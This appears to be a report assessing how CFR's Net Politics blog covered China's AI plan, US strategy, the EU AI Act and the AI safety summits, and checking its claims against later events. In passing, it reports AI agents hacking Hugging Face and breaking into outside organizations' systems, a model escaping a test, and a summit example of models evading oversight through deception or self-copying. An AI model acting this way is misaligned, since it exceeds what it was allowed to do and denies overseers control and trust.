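# How the Net Politics Blog Covered AI Strategy and Global AI Governance

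## The blog, its authors and its kinds of post

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), founded in 1921, is an American membership organization, think tank and publisher that specializes in foreign policy. It describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no institutional positions on policy. CFR presents *Net Politics* as the blog where its experts investigate how information and communication technologies affect security, privacy and international affairs.

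Adam Segal, who directs CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, wrote the first *Net Politics* post, which CFR dates to October 21, 2014. It covers cyberattacks, the scramble for personal data and who will govern the internet, but does not mention AI. Segal described a dispute over internet governance that people were then calling a "digital cold war". One camp wanted to leave governance spread among companies, civil society, engineers and governments. The other wanted a stronger role for states, under the United Nations and its telecommunications agency. Segal thought this picture was too simple, because many states moved between the camps depending on the issue, and some American allies wanted change because they feared that Washington would exploit the dominance of American firms. The blog was therefore covering questions about power and rules before AI became its subject, and most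 of them have come up again in the arguments over AI rules since 2023.

In the launch announcement, *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, CFR promised original analysis, new voices, interviews with technology executives and weekly news round-ups, so the weekly report was planned from the start. CFR already had seventeen blogs at the time, on subjects from energy to Africa, and its *Blogs* page still listed Net Politics beside several others in March 2023.

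### Who wrote for it

Segal was the lead author at the launch. In the blog's first decade, two other regulars, Robert Knake and David Fidler, wrote much of the signed commentary, and outsiders wrote about as much as the regulars. Eight of the fifteen posts in CFR's listing for August 16 to October 11, 2017 carry the byline "Guest Blogger for Net Politics", including one from August 28 on the security vulnerabilities that AI creates. Guests wrote six of the twelve posts in CFR's listing for September 23 to November 18, 2020.

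CFR takes no positions, so each of these people spoke only for themselves. In the autumn of 2020, for example, Knake and Fidler published posts under their own names, five days apart, about the Clean Network, a State Department program to keep Chinese companies out of telecommunications networks. Likewise, if a guest recommended a new international agency for AI and a fellow called it a waste of time, CFR would not have contradicted itself. Whoever signed a post is responsible for any wrong predictions in it.

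By 2024 the main writers were Kat Duffy and Kyle Fendorf, who signed nearly every news report that year. Segal stood in for Duffy once, in August. Duffy joined CFR as a senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy. According to *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow*, the job included writing for Net Politics and overseeing the Cyber Operations Tracker, CFR's database of state-backed hacking. Duffy's previous post, according to CFR's profile, was directing a task force on trust and safety online at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Fendorf was a research associate in Segal's program.

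The last group of authors is small and includes Michael C. Horowitz, who wrote both January 2025 explainers on U.S. AI policy, and Sebastian Elbaum, who co-wrote the blog's two later posts on AI in the federal government and the military.

### How much it published, and when it stopped

On May 30, 2026, the archive of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics* blog held 1,207 posts, listed newest first with 24 to a page. The second page began with the weekly report of September 6, 2024, so the blog had published 24 posts in the almost 21 months since then.

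The 1,183 posts up to that date had taken just under ten years, at an average of 2.3 a week. Afterwards the average was about one every 26 days, and even that flatters the later period, because most of the 24 came in its first fifteen weeks. CFR's front page for the blog, stored in December 2025, and the next page of the same listing together name 21 of them. The *Cyber Week in Review* posts of September 13 and September 20, 2024 make 23. The last is probably the report for September 27, 2024, since that is the one ordinary Friday missing from the autumn's run (the other gap falls on Thanksgiving weekend). On that assumption the recent output looks like this:

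| Period | Weekly and monthly news reports | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 29 to September 6, 2024 (page two) | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| September 7 to December 31, 2024 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| 2025 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| January 1 to May 30, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weekly report, *Cyber Week in Review*, stopped with the issue of December 20, 2024, which opened with a notice that the series would be on hiatus until early 2025 (Duffy and Fendorf 2024). It did not return. The blog's front page has no report between December 2024 and December 2025, and no title from the series appears in CFR's list of the 1,004 items it published in 2025 or in its 2026 list, which runs to late July. Some entries in those lists have no title, so the lists alone are not conclusive. The front page is stronger evidence because 23 of its 24 places are accounted for, which leaves room for at most one report, too few for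 a weekly series.

The blog outlived its weekly report by about a year. CFR dates five posts to 2025 before the autumn, with two in January, two in February and one in August. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), by Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, followed on December 2 and is the latest post that certainly belongs to the blog. By the same page count, at most one more can have appeared before the end of May 2026, so the blog can fairly be called dormant. CFR's 2026 list shows no blog names, so an occasional later post is possible, but nothing suggests a revival.

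Essays and commentary on Net Politics declined before the weekly news report ended. Excluding news reports, the 2017 listing has fifteen posts in eight weeks and the 2020 listing has twelve in eight, while page two of the archive, which covers 23 weeks of 2024, has five. The rate had fallen from nearly two a week to about one a month, but the regular news reports made the decline less visible in the archive. So during the months around the Seoul summit of May 2024, when governments were negotiating over AI safety, Net Politics readers mostly got news in brief.

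CFR's experts kept writing about AI as posts on Net Politics dwindled, but they published elsewhere. In July 2025 seven of them, including Duffy and Horowitz, assessed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in a piece that does not appear in the blog's listing. Segal and Duffy both published on AI elsewhere at CFR in 2026. Net Politics is therefore a poor guide to what CFR's experts have thought since 2024. It is a good record of the years before that, and enough time has now passed to check much of what it said.

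### Three kinds of post, three tests

Guest essays argue for a position, as "Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI", from August 2024, does in its title. They contain predictions, which events can confirm or refute, and recommendations, which are harder to judge. Governments often ignore good advice and follow bad advice, so it isn't enough to check whether anyone acted on a recommendation. It also matters whether the problem the author wanted to prevent occurred, and whether the remedy would plausibly have helped. The same tests apply to commentary by CFR's own fellows, who also argue for positions.

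*Cyber Week in Review* is a news digest that usually had five items of a paragraph each. It should be judged first on its accuracy, mostly in names, dates and figures, and not as a forecast. The issue of December 20, 2024, had one item on TikTok's case at the Supreme Court, one on a ransomware attack in Namibia, one on a licensing dispute between two chip companies and two on AI in Washington. In that issue, Duffy and Fendorf reported that the federal government's inventory of its own AI uses had grown from 710 to 1,757 in a year. They also misspelled the name of Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House task force on AI, but that matters much less than the figure.

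The second check is selection. The editors had only five places a week, so what they left out can show as much about their priorities as what they included. An event that looks decisive in 2026 may have looked minor on the Friday when the report went out, so the fair comparison is with what other people were already treating as important that week.

The third kind, the explainer, came out within hours or days of a new government measure. Horowitz published one on January 13, 2025, the day the Biden administration released its new export controls on AI chips and models, and another on January 24, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI. An author writing that fast can't know how a measure will turn out, but can name what the outcome depends on. According to CFR's summary of the first explainer, implementation would rely on the support of the incoming Trump administration.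 An explainer passes if it named the factor that ended up deciding the outcome, and describing the rules accurately is not enough.

### Four verdicts

A claim *held up* if events by December 2026 matched it on the points the author committed to. It *partly held up* if the author got the direction right but the date, scale or cause wrong, or if only one part of a two-part claim came true. It *failed* if events went the other way, or if its deadline passed without the predicted event.

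The remaining verdict, *cannot be tested*, applies to claims that have no date, claims that depend on a condition that never arose, such as a treaty that nobody signed, and claims that fit any result. For example, Duffy and Fendorf wrote in that last issue that the House task force "may be able to carry forward some findings" under the new administration, and no later event could have proved them wrong. Such hedging is normal in a news digest but is a weakness in an essay that asks a government to act.

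Each verdict applies to one claim, so a post can have several verdicts. For a weekly item, *held up* means that the report was right when it appeared, even if a court or a president later reversed the decision it described.

The following sections examine a selection of the 1,207 posts, chosen because they deal with AI strategy, regulation, summits or the risks of advanced models. These subjects were never most of the blog's output. The thirteen weekly reports from September 13 to December 20, 2024, whose headlines are known contain 65 items, of which 14, or about a fifth, concern AI, not counting items on chips. The selection is also not random, because posts with a clear thesis are easier to find and more tempting to check. It probably has a larger share of claims that can be judged right or wrong than the blog as a whole, so a tally of the verdicts does not measure the blog's average accuracy.

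This report also leaves out posts from CFR's other blogs, several of which covered AI. CFR marks Net Politics posts with the words "from Net Politics", sometimes next to the name of a program. The report therefore doesn't count "A Sputnik Moment for Artificial Intelligence Geopolitics" as evidence about Net Politics, because it reads like a Net Politics essay but appeared on The Internationalist, CFR's blog on global governance. It also excludes "Artificial Intelligence Enters the Political Arena", which CFR credits to Women Around the World.

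## Guest essays on AI strategy and regulation

### Laskai on China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 the Chinese government released its Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals through 2030. The following month Lorand Laskai, then a research associate in CFR's Asia studies program, asked whether the plan would work in *Beijing's AI Strategy*. He framed AI as a race that China meant to win by old-fashioned central planning.

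Laskai put China's AI industry at about RMB 10 billion ($1.5 billion). The government wanted RMB 400 billion ($60 billion) by 2025 and RMB 1 trillion ($150 billion) by 2030, so the industry had to grow fortyfold in eight years to meet the first goal. Laskai called this a tall order because the plan listed many technologies to master but few concrete steps for mastering them. He read the plan as a signal to officials in the ministries and provinces about what matters to Chinese leaders, who often publish plans for this purpose, and he didn't treat its vagueness as a sign of failure.

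Laskai also saw a problem with that reading, because officials already knew AI was a priority. Shanghai, Tianjin and several ministries had AI policies, the national academies had started "megaprojects", and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily. He attributed the plan to bureaucratic politics, arguing that the Ministry of Science and Technology wanted to win back control of AI research from other ministries and the academies through a new office for carrying out the plan. He warned that this could hurt innovation because it added a layer of bureaucracy and senior ministry officials had a record of interfering in research funding for short-term political ends.

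Laskai predicted that the more spectacular parts of the plan would probably fall by the wayside. His examples of its grand visions included "smart courts" that would streamline everything from evidence to trial, and software to forecast what the public wants from government. He thought the plan might still succeed because China was committing resources to spreading AI through the whole society. He supported this with a muddled comparison to electricity, writing that AI's effects would be immediate, like electricity's, and then pointing out that the United States did not finish electrifying until 1950. The second point supports his forecast better, because a patient state can do more when a technology takes decades to spread.

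By official figures, China passed both goals in 2025. Industry minister Li Lecheng valued the core AI industry at more than RMB 1.2 trillion that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

It is less clear how much of that growth is real. Growing from RMB 10 billion to 1.2 trillion in eight years takes an average increase of about 82 percent a year, but Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports an estimate of 40 percent growth in 2025, during a worldwide AI boom. Officials are therefore probably counting many products that Laskai's starting figure left out. The 40 percent estimate comes from a research institute under the industry ministry. Ma's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that a second institute affiliated with the same ministry put 2025 revenue in China's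 "AI core sector" at RMB 4.77 trillion, about four times the RMB 1.2 trillion figure.

Even so, it is hard to argue that the 2025 goal was missed. The first institute attributes 55 percent of the industry to applications, the category in which ordinary software is most easily counted as AI. Excluding all applications would leave about RMB 540 billion, still above the goal.

Laskai's reading of the plan as a signal has held up well. In March 2026 Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about China's newest five-year plan. In the resulting *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described how local governments had responded to such signals by racing to build data centers to meet their targets, often without checking whether they had the electricity or the customers.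 The new plan directs them to coordinate.

The warning about the science ministry cannot be tested, because the ministry did not keep the lead. In March 2023 the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct the field, and the ministry lost several functions to other ministries. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, led the drafting of that year's rules on generative AI, and the science ministry was one of six co-signers. Laskai's underlying worry about state-run research has some support. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in the DigiChina forum that too many Chinese discoveries stay in state universities and institutes, and that the new plan's emphasis on companies is a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

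The two-part forecast partly held up. The broad push has gone far. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of manufacturers above a modest size had adopted AI, according to Li's figures in Xinhua. At least a modest version of the smart court, one of the showier parts, also survived, since China's top court told judges in 2022 to build AI into their work by 2025 while keeping decisions in human hands. Laskai didn't say which showier parts would fail or by when, so this half of the forecast is too vague to judge firmly.

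China has not won the race that Laskai described, but in late 2026 its best models are only some months behind the strongest American ones. Li reported that China ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source models, and Chorzempa noted that people commonly describe Chinese labs as fast followers that focus on spreading open models. In 2017 Laskai expected Beijing's own bureaucracy to be the main obstacle, but the US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which began in 2022, proved to be a larger one.

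### Rotenberg and Hickok on American strategy

Marc Rotenberg and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, asked whose values would shape the rules for AI. Their essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, came out on August 22, 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

Rotenberg and Hickok contrasted the United States, which had no national strategy for AI policy, with other powers. The EU was preparing its AI Act, the Council of Europe was drafting the first international convention on AI, and China had new laws on personal data and recommendation algorithms. They praised three US administrations for keeping AI policy coherent within the executive branch, and credited Washington with a leading role in the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But they argued that the country had neither a legislative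 agenda nor a clear statement of principles, so neither allies nor adversaries knew what it wanted. They recommended pressing ahead with the AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office had launched in 2021 but which had since stalled. After reviewing the policies of fifty countries, they called it possibly the most significant AI policy initiative in the United States.

Rotenberg and Hickok reported that more than fifty countries, including Russia and China, had endorsed the OECD principles, which weakens the case. If governments that they wanted to distinguish from democracies could endorse "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, another statement of principles was unlikely to separate the two, and binding rules would be needed.

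The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, about six weeks after the essay. By October 12 Rotenberg had published an article comparing it with a 1973 government report on computer records, according to CAIDP's *Commentaries*. The *Blueprint* had five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Biden administration drew on these principles in later instructions to federal agencies, but they had no legal force and Congress did not turn them into law. In August 2024 another pair of guest authors wrote on the same blog that the government had issued no binding AI regulations.

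Rotenberg and Hickok had expected progress on the project to build trust and restore American leadership. The government took their advice, but there is little sign that the resulting nonbinding paper did either, and the next administration dropped the approach. The national strategy they wanted arrived in July 2025 as the AI Action Plan, but its stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as Chorzempa pointed out in the DigiChina forum. That aim is much closer to Laskai's framing than to Rotenberg and Hickok's.

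### The AI Act, from the 2023 deal to the 2026 delay

Rotenberg and Hickok also wrote that the AI Act would bring in comprehensive, risk-based regulation "when it is adopted in 2023". They were right about the content but a few months early on the date. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the EU's two legislative bodies gave final approval in the spring of 2024.

*Cyber Week in Review* covered the final stretch of the AI Act negotiations in two issues. On December 8, 2023, Duffy and Fendorf reported that talks had stalled because France, Germany and Italy wanted to protect their own AI developers, and that the European Parliament had postponed a press conference. The report was accurate when published, but negotiators reached a deal late that night. It looks odd now that the editors put the AI Act fourth of five items, below one on a Brazilian councilman who had used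 ChatGPT to write an ordinance about water meters.

The next issue opened with the Act. Duffy and Fendorf explained that makers of "high-impact" general-purpose models would have to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. They cited experts who thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 would qualify, with Google's Gemini likely to follow. They also quoted President Emmanuel Macron's complaint that the EU would be regulating things "that we no longer produce or invent". The item ended with a forecast that enforcement would not begin until 2026.

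That forecast was correct for the models the item was mostly about, since the Commission gained its powers over them on August 2, 2026, but it left out the parts of the Act that took effect much sooner. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and the eight original bans on unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The timetable below follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026.

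| Date | What applies | What the EU changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Eight banned uses | Nothing |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models; penalties, except fines on those makers | Nothing |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement, including fines on model makers | Took out the high-risk rules |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI content by older systems | Added the ban; gave older systems four more months |
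| December 2, 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Moved from August 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Moved from August 2027 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and Parliament passed it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the member states adopted it on June 29. The law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that it took effect on July 27, which was only six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

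Part of the reason was practical. Companies can show that they comply by following official technical standards, but the two European standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, only one standard, on quality management, was ready by October 2026. Politics also mattered, because EU leaders had been calling for lighter regulation since late 2024. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and merely bought time. That seems a fair description of the postponement, but it fits the other amendments less well, since they add a new ban and stop the Act from applying directly to some products.

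Enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models has gone ahead on schedule. The Commission can now inspect their models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after these powers took effect, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

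### Whether the rules spread

Rotenberg and Hickok reported that many people expected the Act to have a Brussels Effect, as the EU's data protection law had, though they didn't quite predict this themselves. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, or governments may copy the rules. The evidence differs for each.

The high-risk part of the Act can't have had much effect on companies yet, because it does not apply until the end of 2027. The rules for models are more promising. According to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how recent safety incidents had changed their risk assessments and security practices. A lab that changes how it tests or secures a model to satisfy the EU will probably do so for everyone, because it trains the model once.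 This is a reason to expect a Brussels Effect, but it is not yet evidence of one.

South Korea is the best example of a government following the EU. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much like the EU's high-risk category. China has taken a different approach. In the DigiChina forum, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang described how Chinese regulators often let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete harms appear, which is nearly the opposite of writing comprehensive rules in advance. The United States has not followed the EU either. The EU failed to win President Trump over to common rules, and after the midterm elections of November 2026 it began a new push for a global pact, as Uuk noted. The EU would have less need of a pact if its rules were spreading on their own.

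The essay's expectation therefore held up only partly, at best. Rotenberg and Hickok also suggested that countries in Africa and Asia might adopt Chinese-style regulation, a "Beijing Effect". So far the spread of Chinese open models is easier to document than the spread of Chinese rules.

### Corrigan and Daniels on existing regulators

Jack Corrigan and Owen J. Daniels of CSET published *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI* on August 20, 2024. They asked which part of the government should regulate AI, and argued that AI systems are tools and that most areas where people use them already have a regulator. They were responding to some members of Congress who wanted a new agency for AI, on the assumption that the job was too big and too novel for any existing regulator.

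They gave three reasons for starting with existing agencies. The first was speed, since nobody would have to wait for a divided Congress. The second was expertise, because it is easier to teach an aviation specialist how AI works than to teach an AI specialist aviation and every other industry. The third, which they thought was perhaps the strongest, was legal. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and onboard equipment, whether or not the equipment contains AI. Corrigan and Daniels had analyzed the FAA's powers in a longer report, and they expected most other regulators to find that existing law gave them the authority they needed too.

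Corrigan and Daniels acknowledged that agencies would need new testing standards and more technical staff, and that some uses of AI would fall outside every existing mandate. They also addressed *Loper Bright*, the June 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law. They thought the decision made existing powers more attractive, because agencies would not spend scarce resources on new processes that courts might strike down. This argument is only partly convincing, because an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is now more exposed to legal challenge, and the safest basis for a rule is a new law that explicitly mentions AI.

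A bigger problem is that their argument covers uses of AI much better than it covers the models themselves. The FAA can set standards for an autopilot, but a frontier AI model that writes code, gives medical advice and browses the web belongs to no single industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written a month before the essay, examined this gap and concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing such models would almost certainly need new legislation, though laws on defense production and exports might provide part of it. The two positions are compatible, because the CSET report behind the essay recommended existing powers as the best strategy "at least in the near term", and for sectors that agencies already regulate.

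Since then governments have mostly done both, relying on existing bodies to regulate uses of AI. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than a thousand medical devices that contain AI under its ordinary device law. Even the EU, which created the most new regulatory structures, moved toward Corrigan and Daniels's position in 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement describes amendments that exempt industrial machinery from direct application of the AI Act and let the Commission add AI safety requirements under the older machinery law instead. The Commission can also limit the Act where the rules for medical devices, toys or lifts already have similar requirements. National authorities remain in charge of AI in policing, border control, the courts and finance.

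Governments have written new laws for AI models. The EU put its new AI Office in charge of supervision. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's existing emergency services office. Several countries have also set up AI safety institutes, but these test models and do not regulate them. Corrigan and Daniels expected no comprehensive AI package from Congress before 2025, and none came, though few people at the time expected one.

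The EU's experience supports their argument about speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules on models until August 2026, when its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Days before enforcement began, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had broken into outside organizations' systems, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A sector regulator would have had even less basis to act, since the agents were not part of any product it had approved.

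## Weekly reports on the AI summits, the UN and the G7

*Cyber Week in Review* had to cover AI diplomacy as it happened, while guest authors could choose when to write. Between October 18 and November 2, 2023, President Xi Jinping proposed a Chinese plan for governing AI, the UN set up an advisory body on AI, the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers, and the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

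### Bletchley and its rivals

Duffy gave Xi's plan the most prominent place of the four, opening the October 20 report with it. The Global AI Governance Initiative called for a system to test and grade AI risks, an international institution to govern AI, and help for developing countries. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct AI development in some countries. Duffy reported that the initiative was expected to bring together all 155 countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. That has not happened. Nearly two years later, China was still proposing an international body to govern AI, now under the name World AI Cooperation Organization.

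*Cyber Week in Review* gave the UN one sentence, after the words "in similar news" at the end of the October 27 item on the EU AI Act. It called the UN's new advisory body an "advisory board". Such brief coverage was defensible because the UN had announced the body only the day before and had given it no powers.

The reports of November 3 and November 9 both omit the G7 code, which lists eleven actions for companies that build advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting what the models can and can't do. The G7 published it on October 30, the same day President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Duffy led with the order, which makes sense because it used the Defense Production Act to make developers share their safety tests with the government, while the code was voluntary. Still, readers who relied on these reports would not have heard of a code that leaders of ten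 countries and the EU singled out for support at Seoul six months later.

The Bletchley summit was the third item in the November 3 issue, below a lawsuit over the SolarWinds hack. Duffy named some of the guests, including Vice President Kamala Harris and China's vice minister of science and technology, and explained that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted the UK to act as an intermediary between the United States, the EU and China. Duffy also included critics, who thought that the focus on frontier AI was too narrow and that the summit had not included enough independent researchers. Duffy reported that the American and British governments would each launch an AI safety institute, and that participants agreed that AI-driven disinformation was one of the most important and immediate threats.

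The point about disinformation distorts what the governments had signed. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed disinformation as a risk that frontier AI could amplify. Duffy did not mention the declaration or that China had joined it, which was arguably the main news for a foreign policy blog. The only remark about China's role came from Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden, who thought it inappropriate for China to attend every session.

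Two more results are missing. The UK Government announced in *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that governments and companies had agreed on a plan to test new models before and after release, so that companies would no longer be the only ones checking their own products. The countries also backed a report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the state of the science.

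Timing explains little of this, because the governments had agreed on the declaration on the first day of the summit and the testing plan came out the day before the report did. Digital Watch, a digital policy newsletter from Geneva, led its next issue with the testing agreement and also mentioned the G7 principles and Xi's announcement. In its November 16 newsletter, CSET (2023) credited the summit with a few concrete takeaways.

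Duffy's report a week later, on November 9, still did not mention Bletchley, the UN or the G7, although three of its five items touched on AI: Baidu's order for more than 1,500 Huawei chips, a Senate bill to make federal agencies follow an existing AI risk framework, and new disclosure rules for political ads on Meta's platforms.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit got much better coverage. Duffy and Fendorf opened the report of May 24, 2024, with it and made it the longest item of the week. They described the first day as a virtual meeting between Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, which understates it. Sunak and Yoon were hosting leaders from eight other countries and the EU, and together they adopted the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

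The item mainly reported that the U.S. Commerce Department was launching an international consortium of AI safety institutes. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States, the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office would take part, and Duffy and Fendorf added that the group would probably grow. All six joined, as did Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. But "launching" somewhat overstated the progress, since the leaders had only stated a "shared ambition" to develop a network, and it did not meet until November.

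Duffy and Fendorf also wrote that the consortium would build on a cooperative framework between the American and British institutes, unveiled at Bletchley in November 2023. This is partly right. On November 2, 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed a partnership with the American institute as already agreed. But most of the framework dates from April 1, 2024, when the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum added plans for a common approach to evaluating models, at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, possible staff exchanges and the sharing of information, according to the UK Government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

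In the best-known part of the item, Duffy and Fendorf reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and others had agreed to shut down their most advanced models if they could not rein in certain risks. News stories that week often described the agreement this way, but its text is weaker. In AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is mainly a promise to hold a model back. It could cover withdrawing one already in use, but the text doesn't mention shutting anything down. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

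The item was right that the companies had not specified the extreme risks, and this was its sharpest observation. But it left out an important fact: each company had committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit in France, including its thresholds and how it chose them. A reader of the blog would have concluded that the pledge was empty, rather than that the details were due later.

Governments had also begun to fill the gap. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave two examples of severe risk. One was a model that helps terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Duffy and Fendorf mentioned neither example. The second must have seemed remote to many readers in 2024, two years before the agent break-ins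 that the EU is now investigating.

The item also doesn't mention China. The Chinese government had signed at Bletchley but was not among the 27 that signed the ministers' statement. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the sixteen companies that made the commitments, as were two firms from the United Arab Emirates. Duffy and Fendorf named only three American companies, leaving out the Chinese and Emirati ones, whose presence was the most unusual thing about the list from a foreign policy point of view.

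They ended by noting that civil society had a much smaller presence than at Bletchley and that most of the non-governmental participants were large developers of AI models. Six months earlier the blog had relayed complaints that Bletchley left out independent researchers, so it was already a low standard. The small presence of civil society mattered because companies write their own thresholds and grade themselves against them. Outsiders are the obvious check, but the commitments require companies only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

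### Whether companies defined the risks

Most of the large developers kept the promise. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. By late 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten of those twelve were original signatories. The other eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not kept the promise, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral, the leading French developer, among those without a framework, and notes that IBM had only summarized its existing practices.

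The frameworks do name risks. Amazon's covers the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and AI that automates AI research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the Bengio report that Duffy left out of the Bletchley item. The report describes the frameworks as sets of "if-then commitments", under which a company takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

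It is less clear that the thresholds bind anyone. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the twelve frameworks low scores against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the wording too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) similarly argued that companies had set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that because outsiders often can't compare or audit them, a company can defend a fast release while claiming to be as careful as its competitors.

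Duffy and Fendorf's remark about undefined risks was right when they made it, and it has held up better than the pledge. Companies have since said what they are worried about, but they have been much less exact about the point at which they would stop. Laws in the EU and California now require safety frameworks, which should reduce the number of companies without one but won't by itself make the thresholds comparable.

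### Frontier AI in the autumn of 2024

The blog covered frontier AI again on October 4, 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the largest models. Duffy and Fendorf clearly explained that the bill would have required developers to test large models before release and build in a "kill switch" to shut them off, and would have let the state attorney general sue over serious harm. They quoted opponents and supporters, and described Geoffrey Hinton and other academics behind a letter supporting the bill as leading voices warning about existential risk. But they ended with Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who complained that a quarrel within Silicon Valley was obscuring "the broader stakes for the public".

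According to Duffy and Fendorf, Newsom thought the bill focused too much on frontier models and neglected broader risks to society. In his veto message, he argued more specifically that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. This objection can't have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later also targets frontier developers. That law drops the kill switch and mandatory pre-release testing, which suggests that he cared more about the burden on companies than about the focus on frontier models.

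Three weeks after the veto, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. Duffy and Fendorf led with it and treated it mostly as a question of balancing innovation against rights and democratic values. They covered the prohibited uses, the chip supply chain, intelligence on rivals and immigration policy for skilled workers. They left out the clause that mattered most for frontier AI, which made the U.S. AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. *Policy Highlights, Week of October 21, 2024* (Makaryan, 2024) included that clause in a three-sentence summary. Duffy and Fendorf sensibly warned that the memorandum's status under a second Trump administration was unclear, though that warning cannot be tested.

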